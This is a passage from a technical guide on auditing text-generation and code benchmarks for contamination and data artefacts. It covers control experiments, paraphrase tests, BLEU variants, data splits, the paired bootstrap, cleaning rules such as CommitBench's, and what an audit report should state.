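| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

When the contaminated items were easy, the reported score was almost right, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. Removing them made the test harder and the estimate less accurate. When the contaminated items were hard, both corrections reduced the error, but it was still large.

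Length is also a confound in text generation, as it was with the short formulas in the hieroglyph study. An auditor can reduce it by comparing flagged and clean items of similar length and type, though unrecorded differences will remain. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) cautions that the clean items in its own overlap analysis are not guaranteed to come from the same distribution as the whole test.

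### Retraining without the flagged data

In the worked example, retraining provides the control, as long as the researchers score both versions of the model on both groups of items. Tao and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, scored the original model on both groups but the retrained model only on the items that remained after cleaning.

Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 97.44 BLEU on the removed items depended on having similar messages in training. A model that had never seen the bot's template would probably have done very badly on it, but might still have produced some of the trivial messages, such as "update readme".

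Removing data also leaves the model less to learn from. If a developer deletes 16% of the training set, the control should include the same number of unaffected items in their place. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of removing the artefact with the effect of training on less data.

### Inserting the artefact on purpose

An experimenter who inserts the artefact can choose the affected items at random, so they are no easier on average than the others. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a design with 200 inserted items and 200 held-out ones. Each contaminated model has a clean counterpart with the same starting point, background text and number of training steps. The estimate is the contaminated model's gap between the two groups minus the clean model's gap, the same subtraction as in the worked example. The experimenters repeated it with five random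 seeds. The starting model's training data may already have included the benchmark, so they claim to measure only the effect of the additional exposure.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used two models as each other's controls. The test had 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four values to choose from. The correct value was linked to a made-up key, and nothing in the task revealed the link. One model learned the links for half of the tasks, and its twin learned those for the other half. Every task could therefore be compared between a model that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks didn't distort the comparison.

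| Model | Task | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

The unexposed models were right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing. The exposed ones did better, but not by much, considering that each training record occurred 32 times. These numbers can't serve as a standard correction for other benchmarks, because the models in this experiment could only guess at answers they hadn't seen, while a translator can work out much of an unfamiliar sentence. Even within this experiment, the larger model gained more on SQL and less on Python.

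The effect also depends on how many copies of the test are in the training data and on how the system generates text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Models trained on up to about 10 copies solved hardly more problems than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply.

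Much of the gain disappeared at higher sampling temperatures, which make models choose their words more randomly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Long solutions were also harder to reproduce than short ones, because one wrong token could lead the model away from the memorised text.

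The largest of these models had 344 million parameters. In Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiment, even one copy noticeably affected a model with 8 billion parameters. An auditor who wants to explain a published score should therefore match the original system's size, dose and sampling settings as closely as possible.

### Effects on the clean items

The subtraction in the worked example assumes that exposure leaves the clean items' scores unchanged. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, found a case where exposure changed them. They trained small models on 60 of 120 maths questions and measured how much better the models did on the original wording than on rewritten versions.

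For SmolLM2-360M, exposure raised this advantage by 2.0 points over a control trained on other arithmetic. But the advantage was no larger on the 60 leaked questions than on the 60 others. The researchers think the model had learned the style of the whole set. Comparing the contaminated model's scores on leaked and unleaked questions would therefore have missed the effect.

In the worked example, suppose the control had scored 27 on the clean items instead of 30. Exposure would then have added 20 points on the flagged items and 3 on the clean ones, or 6.4 overall. Subtracting the control's gap between flagged and clean items from the exposed version's gap would give only 17 points for the flagged items. Comparing the two versions directly on each group is safer.

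### Rewritten items as a control

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, but they can paraphrase the test set, as Chen and colleagues did with FLORES. The paraphrase may be harder than the original, so a clean model also needs to be tested on both versions.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, than on the original. Without the clean models' drop as a baseline, every model would have looked contaminated.

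One study ranked 47 public models on the original items of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases of those items. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model deliberately trained on the maths test GSM8K fell 17 places on the paraphrases, so the method could detect a large effect.

This is good evidence that memorised wording didn't greatly change the order of those models, though a move of three places can matter near the top. It is weaker evidence for the first half of the paper's title because, as Xiao and Cheng acknowledge, their method can't detect inflation that all models share. The rankings would match equally well if every model had gained ten points or none.

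A paraphrase can also trigger a memorised answer. Opoku and Banahene leaked GSM8K questions to four models and compared the scores with those on questions they hadn't leaked. The leaked questions gained 25 points in their original wording and 19 points in paraphrases the models had never seen. An auditor comparing the two wordings would have found only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that this comparison would miss about 76% of the effect, with a wide confidence interval of 50% to 113%.

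In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gains vanished when the problems were reworded. This may be because their small models could hardly solve any of the problems without memorising them. For a more capable model, a small gap between scores on the original and paraphrased problems is weak evidence that the inflation is small.

### What a failed dummy baseline leaves open

A dummy baseline takes the least work of the four designs. A high score is strong evidence of a problem with the benchmark, and is much more informative than a low score. On ELI5, for example, repeating the question five times beat two real systems, which revealed a problem with the benchmark without any retraining.

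Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers that are given only part of the input. In one of their artificial versions of SNLI, every item occurs three times, once with each label, and the name of the label replaces the first sentence. A classifier given only the second sentence can't do better than chance, because the same text occurs with all three labels, but a classifier given both sentences can label every item correctly.

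Testing the first sentence alone would expose that trick, but not their version with a code word in each sentence:

| First sentence | With B in the second | With D in the second | With F in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so one code word alone rules nothing out.

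The real SNLI has subtler patterns of this kind. Researchers had labelled items "hard" if a classifier failed on them when it saw only the second sentence. Feng and colleagues added a single noun from the first sentence, which was enough to solve 15% of these items. A clean subset made up of a baseline's failures can still contain artefacts that the baseline could not use.

Filtering a dataset with such baselines has the same weakness. SWAG, a multiple-choice test, uses wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers failed to detect. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues warn that this kind of filtering may make a dataset too difficult only for the classifiers used to build it.

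The same reasoning applies to text generation. Copying the opening of the article scores poorly on XSum, which rules out one shortcut but doesn't test for the unsupported details in most of its references. A dummy can even fail to exploit the shortcut it was designed to test. In the hieroglyph study, a dummy that looked up the most similar source scored far below the neural models on the items with repeated references.

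### Scores that don't average

The arithmetic in the worked example requires a metric that averages item scores. BLEU for a whole test set is not such an average, so it generally doesn't equal the average of two groups' BLEU scores weighted by group size.

Tao and colleagues scored the same commit message model with ordinary BLEU (B-Moses), with B-Norm and with B-CC, another variant suited to short messages. The fourth column here is the average of the two groups, weighted by their number of items:

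| Metric | 479 removed items | 2,521 remaining items | Weighted average | Reported for all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Moses | 97.44 | 11.38 | 25.12 | 34.03 |
| B-Norm | 94.43 | 19.09 | 31.12 | 31.11 |
| B-CC | 95.00 | 12.86 | 25.98 | 26.00 |

B-Norm and B-CC evidently average the scores of individual messages, so an auditor can split their totals between the removed items and the rest. The removed items contributed 15.1 of the 31.1 B-Norm points. For B-Moses, an auditor with a control system could replace the real system's outputs on the flagged items with the control's and recompute BLEU over the whole set.

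The choice of BLEU version also changed rankings. PtrGNCMsg, a neural model that can copy words from the code, scored higher than Jiang and colleagues' model on B-Moses (35.41 against 34.03) but lower on B-Norm (29.86 against 31.11). The score of a single message can also vary widely between versions. When the reference was "Fix merge conflicts" and the output was "fix merge conflicts", B-Moses was 0, B-CC was 25 and B-Norm was 100. An auditor can compare a published score with a new one only if both come from the same version.

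### Splits that changed the best system

Tao and colleagues also found that the best system depended on how they split the data. Repeated messages favoured NNGen, the nearest-neighbour system. Only 4.67% of the original test items repeated both the code change and the message of a training item, so most of the repeated messages came with a different code change.

NNGen's B-Norm score was 34.74 on the original data but 9.07 on another dataset, whose makers had removed duplicates. The neural model CoDiSum scored highest on that dataset, with 15.45. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including the types of file they cover, so the fall in NNGen's score does not measure how much the duplicates contributed.

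Tao and colleagues then collected 450,000 commits in each of five programming languages and split them at random by commit, by time and by project, much as Nie and colleagues did with code comments. The figures are average B-Norm scores over the five languages:

| System | By commit | By time | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 | 9.86 | 5.97 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 | 12.98 | 8.61 |
| NMT | 14.18 | 8.41 | 6.46 |
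| Jiang and colleagues' model | 14.12 | 6.82 | 5.83 |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 | 11.17 | 7.76 |

NNGen drops from first place to third with the split by time and to fourth with the split by project. CoDiSum is last in the first column and second in the other two. Each split has its own test items, so score differences between columns don't measure inflation, but models can be compared fairly within a column.

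Another experiment with NMT, an older neural translation model, varied the training data but kept the test commits the same. NMT scored 3.57 on average after training on other projects, 14.45 after training only on the project being tested, and 17.02 after training on both. For a team choosing a tool for a new project, the relevant scores are therefore in the last column of the table, where the tool that usually scores best ranks nearly last.

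### The paired bootstrap

A gap between two systems' scores may also be due to chance in which items the test contains. Translation researchers usually check for this with the paired bootstrap, which Koehn proposed in 2004. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes the method, which draws sentences at random from the original test set, with repetition, to create new test sets, and then scores both systems on each.

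A test with five items shows how this works:

| Item | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Average | 36 | 35 | +1 |

One random draw of five items might be 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, which puts A ahead by 9 points. Another might be 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, which puts B ahead by 6. A's one-point lead depends on item 1 alone. About a third of all draws (0.8⁵, or 33%) don't include that item, and B leads in all of them.

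The draw is "paired" because both systems get the same items each time. In Python, the procedure is:

```python
import random

def paired_bootstrap(items, score, draws=1000):
    gaps = []
    for _ in range(draws):
        sample = random.choices(items, k=len(items))
        gaps.append(score(sample, "A") - score(sample, "B"))
    gaps.sort()
    return gaps[25], gaps[974]   # about 95% of the gaps lie between these
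```

The function `score` computes the metric for the whole sample, so the method also works for BLEU, which is not an average of per-item scores. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of metrics for generated code, used the method because tests such as Wilcoxon's require such an average.

For the 1,000-item example, suppose the differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. The bootstrap would give roughly these intervals:

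| Items | A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | +0.6 | −0.7 to +1.9 |
| 200 flagged | +15.0 | +12.2 to +17.8 |
| 800 clean | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 |

A's overall lead could easily be due to chance, but B's lead on the clean items probably isn't. With only 20 flagged items, the middle interval would extend almost 9 points in each direction.

Real results vary in the same way. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) tested systems on 371 sentences. A difference of 3.72 BLEU was significant, with an interval of 3.16 to 4.30, but one of 1.02 was not. In *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022), every BLEU difference above 0.9 was significant. Significance also depended on the metric. For English to Russian, one group of systems had no significant differences in BLEU, but almost all of them differed significantly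 in COMET.

The units that are resampled should be independent. Singh collected 16 answers per task, and so resampled whole tasks rather than single answers. Near-duplicates should also be resampled together, as should items from the same document.

The bootstrap doesn't account for differences between training runs. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, exposure seemed to have a larger effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B (4.3 points) than on SmolLM2-360M (2.0 points), but only the smaller effect was statistically clear. Qwen's results varied about four times as much from one training run to the next.

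A statistically significant difference can still be entirely due to an artefact. If a fifth of the items contain boilerplate, about a fifth of every random draw will too, and the system that reproduces the boilerplate will keep scoring higher.

### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the scores

An auditor who tries 20 overlap thresholds and reports the one with the largest effect will usually find an apparent effect. A fixed threshold can also be misleading if it is very low, because the flagged group will then include many harmless matches.

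Singh and colleagues judged overlap rules by their effect on scores. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold at which the full score minus the clean score, divided by the standard error of that difference, was highest. By this method, the largest Llama 1 model gained about 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On COPA and SIQA, up to about half of the items matched the training data, but no threshold showed a meaningful gain.

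Wei and colleagues tried a version of this rule on their paired models, using a memorisation score instead of n-gram overlap. It reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 2.1 when contamination was heavy and random, but raised it from 1.8 points to 7.4 when each contaminated item had only one copy in the training data. Because the rule selects the largest gain, it probably overcorrects when the true gain is small. The estimates of 18 and 25 points may therefore be somewhat too high, and they could also include differences in difficulty.

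The simplest safeguard is to fix the threshold before scoring any system. If that isn't possible, an auditor can choose it on one half of the items, estimate the effect on the other half, and publish the results for the other thresholds too. Opoku and Banahene fixed their main comparisons before training their models. The result for Qwen, the model they had registered for the test, was inconclusive, and they reported it as inconclusive even though the second model gave a clear result.

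## Correcting the benchmark and reporting what was found

An auditor who has estimated what an artefact does to scores still has to decide what to do about the data. There are six main options:

| Correction | Suits | Main cost | Old outputs still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged items | Automatic text, broken pages | Valid items may go too | Yes |
| Cap repeats | Stock phrases that people really use | The cap is arbitrary | Yes |
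| Re-split the data | Overlap between training and test sets | Every system needs retraining | No |
| Rewrite references | Errors, stilted translations, unsupported facts | Skilled labour | Yes |
| Change the metric | Very common n-grams | The flaws stay in the data | Yes |
| Keep the data and report separate scores | Any artefact that a program can flag | Readers may still quote only the overall score | Yes |

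Only the last option leaves the published score unchanged. The other five break the comparison with earlier results, but anyone who has an old system's outputs can usually restore it by rescoring them on the remaining items, against new references or with another metric. Re-splitting harms the comparison most, because an old system may have trained on items that are now in the test set.

Old outputs are hard to get. Gehrmann and colleagues found that only 2 of 65 papers had released their systems' outputs on the test set. Whoever corrects a benchmark should run several systems on the original and corrected versions and publish both sets of scores, so that later readers have some way to relate new results to old ones.

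The right correction depends on the artefact. Maintainers can delete the commit bot's messages, since nobody needs a system that writes them. Capping them at ten would have been gentler, leaving 10 among 2,626 test items instead of 384 among 3,000. Capping makes more sense for replies such as "I don't know", which should stay in a dialogue test in small numbers.

If an item's source is sound but its reference is wrong, correcting the reference makes the item usable. Gehrmann and colleagues cite the E2E dataset, in which systems describe a restaurant from a list of its attributes. Cleaning the dataset cut the rate of missing or wrong attributes in systems' output by up to 97%, so researchers had probably blamed the systems for many errors that came from the data. Rewriting references for style takes more work. The paraphrased German references gave a better ranking of translation systems,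 but linguists had to rework every sentence.

A new metric such as CrystalBLEU can discount common n-grams, but it doesn't remove boilerplate or wrong references from the benchmark. Reporting both the old and new scores lets readers compare results with earlier work, and translation researchers often do this already. Yang and colleagues found that COMET had been the second most used automatic metric in translation papers every year since 2022, behind BLEU.

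Reporting separate scores for flagged and unflagged examples is the safest default, because a reader who disagrees with the auditor's flags can ignore them. However, this doesn't correct the training data, so a system trained on flawed references will still learn the flaws.

### When cleaning raises scores

Removing the bot and trivial messages lowered one commit message system's score from 31.92 BLEU to 14.19, and removing repeated dialogues lowered another system's score from about 34 to 8. Scores rose, however, when Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) cleaned four datasets in *Are We Building on the Rock?*

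Their task was code summarisation, in which a system writes the comment that describes a piece of code. Nine people sorted 1,600 pairs of code and comments from the four datasets and arrived at 12 kinds of noise. Seven affect the comments:

- sentences cut off at a line break
- sentences with extra material attached
- leftover web formatting or addresses
- variable names split into ordinary words
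- remnants of comments in other languages
- questions
- notes about unfinished work

The other five affect the code: empty functions, disabled functions, comments inside the code, automatically generated code and exact duplicates.

Some of these would stand out in an n-gram list. In CSN, one of the four datasets, a comment reads "p builds the jaspic application context p", because the program that extracted it removed the angle brackets from a paragraph tag but kept the letter p. Leftovers of this general kind affected 24.4% of the comments in CSN.

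Shi and colleagues wrote rules for all 12 kinds, deleting some items and repairing others. They then trained three systems on the original data, on the cleaned data and on a random subset of the original data as large as the cleaned set. The systems were the nearest-neighbour method NNGen, a Transformer called NCS, and Rencos, which combines retrieval with generation. The BLEU scores here are averages over the three:

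| Dataset | Noisy items | Deleted | Repaired | Original training data | Random subset | Cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom (Java) | 65.8% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| TLC (Java) | 41.9% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 25.7 | 26.8 | 34.5 |
| CSN (Java) | 37.2% | 29.2% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| PCSD (Python) | 31.2% | 9.3% | 21.9% | 11.6 | 10.8 | 15.5 |

Shi and colleagues report average BLEU gains of 27% for NNGen, 21% for NCS and 24% for Rencos. They divided each gain by the new score, although they divided their BLEU-1 gains by the old score. Dividing the BLEU gains by the old score gives averages of about 40%, 27% and 35%.

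The headline comparisons in this study and the commit message study measure different things, which is why their results look opposite. Shi and colleagues tested every system on the same cleaned test set, whatever data it had trained on. The two commit message scores came from different test sets, and the second lacked the easy items. When the test items were held fixed, cleaning the training data raised BLEU for commit messages too, by about a third, and only cleaning the test set lowered it.

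Shi and colleagues did not report how the original systems scored on the original test items, so we can't tell from their figures whether published scores were too high or too low. They suspect that automatically generated code, which makes up 29.8% of Funcom, offers "easy gain", and that removing it from a test set could lower scores.

Part of the improvement may also come from format. The cleaned references follow the same conventions as the cleaned training data, so a system trained on the original data loses points for conventions it learned from its own references. Some of those lost points are deserved. One output read "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and", and the retrained systems produced a version without the stray words, which any reader would prefer. Other differences, such as "j text field" for "jTextField", matter less. Without human ratings, it is hard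 to say how much better the comments became.

On TLC, NNGen scored 20.74 with all the original training data but 27.51 with a random 77% of it. This is odd because removing training data at random shouldn't help a system that only looks up similar code. Its further rise to 35.19 after cleaning should therefore be interpreted with some caution.

### CommitBench and its rules

A correction is easier to judge if its rules are public. Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo (2024), in *CommitBench*, published theirs for a dataset of commits in six programming languages, along with the number of commits that each rule affected. A commit can break several rules, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

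| Rule | Commits affected | Share of 23.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Diff longer than 512 tokens | 13,296,820 | 57.1% |
| Mostly files outside the six languages | 11,252,158 | 48.3% |
| Message shorter than 8 tokens | 8,070,122 | 34.7% |
| Change to a binary file | 4,026,669 | 17.3% |
| "bot" in a name or e-mail address | 807,335 | 3.5% |
| Message longer than 128 tokens | 783,232 | 3.4% |
| Trivial message | 270,330 | 1.2% |
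| Message not in English | 193,695 | 0.8% |
| Revert (undoing an earlier commit) | 65,868 | 0.3% |

They also removed commits with identical diffs, leaving 1,664,590 commits, about 7% of the total. The rules aimed at automatic and trivial text affected few commits. Most of the reduction came from limits on length and file type, and the limit on diff length was needed mainly because models of the time couldn't process long inputs.

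Because the rules are written down, anyone can check whether they remove valid items. The bot rule deletes a commit if "bot" appears anywhere in the name or e-mail address of its author or committer. It would therefore delete commits by people called Abbott or Talbot, and by anyone with "robotics" in their e-mail address. It could also miss liferay-continuous-integration, the bot that caused the original problem, because its name doesn't contain "bot". Schall and colleagues acknowledge that the rule won't catch every bot.

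One pattern for trivial messages, `update submodule .*`, also matches "update submodule to fix the crash on startup", which gives a good reason for the change. The rule against identical diffs helps prevent leaks, but it can also discard a second, equally valid description of the same change.

The eight-token minimum is the most debatable rule. The median message before the length filters had 11 tokens and a quarter had 6 or fewer, so the rule removes a large part of what programmers write. Some short messages are adequate, as "Fix typo" fully describes a one-letter correction. But short messages can also be poor references. In an example from Schall and colleagues, the human reference was only "modify the testcase". A model trained on CommitBench wrote "Correctly reset the reader index in PlainTextMessageCodec", which describes the change much better. A model trained on another dataset wrote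 "modify the codec", which would have scored higher because it was closer to the reference.

Even published rules can be ambiguous. The paper's text gives a maximum of 512 tokens for both messages and diffs, but its table of filters counts messages over 128 tokens. Releasing the code that applies the rules, as Schall and colleagues did, lets others settle such questions.

In *From Commit Message Generation to History-Aware Commit Message Completion*, Eliseeva, Golubev and colleagues (2023) collected 10.7 million commits in 20 programming languages and measured how many the filtering rules of earlier datasets would have excluded. A limit of 100 tokens per diff would have excluded 84% of the commits, and requiring a message to start with a verb and its object would have excluded 64%. Only 5% of their test commits passed both rules and a third rule about messages of more than one sentence.

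That 5% was also easier than the rest. Eliseeva and colleagues gave RACE, a message generation system, the first quarter of each message and the author's earlier messages, and had it continue. Its B-Norm score was 29.4 on commits that passed all three filters, 22.2 on a random sample and 5.5 on commits that passed none. Long diffs are harder anyway, and the researchers cut them to 512 tokens, so the gap doesn't show that an artefact inflated the scores. It does mean that a score on filtered commits is a poor predictor of how a tool would do in everyday work.

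An auditor can check whether a rule removes good messages by reading a random sample of what it deletes. If 15 of 100 deleted messages are good, the rule should be narrowed, or the items should go into a separately scored group.

Filtering doesn't remove the need for a careful split either. Schall and colleagues call the difference between a random split and a split by project negligible in CommitBench, because the data comes from 72,000 projects. With the project split, their best Transformer's METEOR score fell fairly modestly, from 0.259 to 0.217, but its BLEU score fell by almost half, from 0.053 to 0.028, so I would not treat the project split as optional.

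### Whether repeats belong in the test

Some repetition between training and test data reflects how a system is used. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) describes a case from JsNice, a service that suggests readable variable names for obscured JavaScript. Its developers had noticed that users often submitted files with well-known libraries bundled into them. A system trained on those libraries will do better for these users, so a test without any repeats would understate its performance for them.

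Allamanis agreed, and concluded that the intended use decides whether duplicates belong in the data. Allamanis also showed how to report the effect, by scoring the same trained system on a test set with duplicates from the training data and on one without:

| Task and system | Metric | With duplicates | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming methods, code2vec | F1 | 50.98 | 44.71 |
| Naming variables, JsNice | Accuracy | 55.04% | 34.44% |
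| Completing identifiers, PHOG | Accuracy | 61.43% | 48.94% |
| Writing documentation, a translation model | BLEU | 13.86 | 12.32 |

The 34% figure is the better guide to JsNice for someone who submits only new code, but it is too low for files full of familiar libraries.

Reporting scores for repeated and new items separately is more useful still, because readers can then weight them for their own situation. Suppose System A scores 80 on repeated items and 20 on new ones, while System B scores 60 and 30. If a share r of a user's inputs are repeats and the metric averages over items, A is better when

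$$80r + 20(1-r) > 60r + 30(1-r)$$

which holds when r is above one third. A single overall score conceals this, because it uses whatever share of repeats the benchmark happens to contain. That share is rarely a good estimate of real use. A library may appear a thousand times in a crawl because a thousand projects copied it, without a thousand users ever asking a tool about it.

The repetition objection is therefore a good argument against publishing only a deduplicated score, but it doesn't justify leaving repeats in the data unmarked. It also doesn't apply to benchmarks meant to measure how systems handle new material.

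### How often researchers correct their data

Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers on text generation from three 2021 conferences against a list of good practices:

| Practice | Papers that followed it |
|---|---|
| Discussed or identified problems in the data | 19 of 66 |
| Fixed the problems and released an update | 3 of 13 |
| Added to the dataset's documentation | 1 of 59 |
| Reported results for separate groups of items | 13 of 66 |

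The totals differ because not every practice applied to every paper. The survey recorded whether a paper followed a practice, not how well, so these counts are generous. When a researcher mentions a flaw only in passing, the next user of the dataset has to find it again.

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 67.1% had not removed duplicates or did not mention doing so, 79.8% had not dealt with contamination, and 46.0% had gone through no quality check. Some of the paper's percentages seem to come from an earlier set of 572 benchmarks, so the values may be slightly off.

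We can't tell from these figures whether practice has improved since 2021, because the two surveys looked at different things. Code benchmarks have made some progress, as the number with at least some manual checking rose from 84 among those published in 2024 to 193 among those published in 2025. Poor practice is also partly due to lack of awareness. In a questionnaire by Cao and colleagues, 16% of the 49 respondents did not know that noisy data needed cleaning.

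Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) also observe, in *Data Checklist*, that researchers usually examine a dataset only after a model trained on it has shown problems. They propose automatic tests like those programmers run on software. Each test estimates how much some part of the input helps a model predict the answer. Some tests pass only if this amount is above a set tolerance, others only if it is below. SNLI failed one test because the words shared by its paired sentences, which should reveal almost nothing about the label, supplied 0.289 bits of information about it. The tolerance was 0.01, and the complete text supplied 0.969 bits.

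For an n-gram audit, a script could recount the n-grams in the references before every release and block the release if any 8-gram occurs in more than 1% of references, or if any test reference also appears in the training set. Known exceptions, such as a legal formula, can go on a list with a reason for each.

### What to put in the report

A person should check the automatic flags, and the report should give the result of that check. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compared an automatic error detector with a manual review. The detector found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because it had learned from the same labels it was checking. An n-gram rule doesn't learn from the labels, but it can also miss most of the affected items, even when every item it flags is flagged correctly. An auditor should therefore also read some unflagged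 items.

The audit program can also fail silently. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), one test was meant to change the format of multiple-choice questions, but the program that built the prompts ignored the altered field. Every prompt for two benchmarks was left unchanged, so any model would have looked perfectly robust. Comparing a few items before and after each step catches this kind of mistake.

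*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, is a good model for a release. It has a version number, a record of every correction and a copy of the original file for comparison. Its makers found errors by looking at questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly, and they state that the whole benchmark's error rate is still unknown. They also list about 95 items where they doubted the official answer but couldn't prove it wrong, and left those unchanged.

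Contamination is rarely reported this openly. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types and finds no document that addressed all of them, though its two outside coders often disagreed about which types applied. It recommends a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer.

An audit report should state:

- the version of the benchmark, and where to find the original and corrected files
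- the tokeniser, the normalisation steps, the values of n and any background corpus
- every rule in a form that a program can run, with the number of items it flags in the training, validation and test sets
- when the auditor fixed the thresholds, and how the results change with other thresholds
- how many flagged and unflagged items people read, and how many of each the rule got wrong
- whether the auditor deleted, repaired or kept each flagged item, and why
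- scores for the same outputs on all items, flagged items and clean items, with the metric's exact version, the number of items and a confidence interval
- the scores of any dummy baselines, and which systems the auditor retrained and on what data
- where to find the systems' outputs
- which artefacts the auditor did not look for or could not have found, such as paraphrases or overlap with private training data
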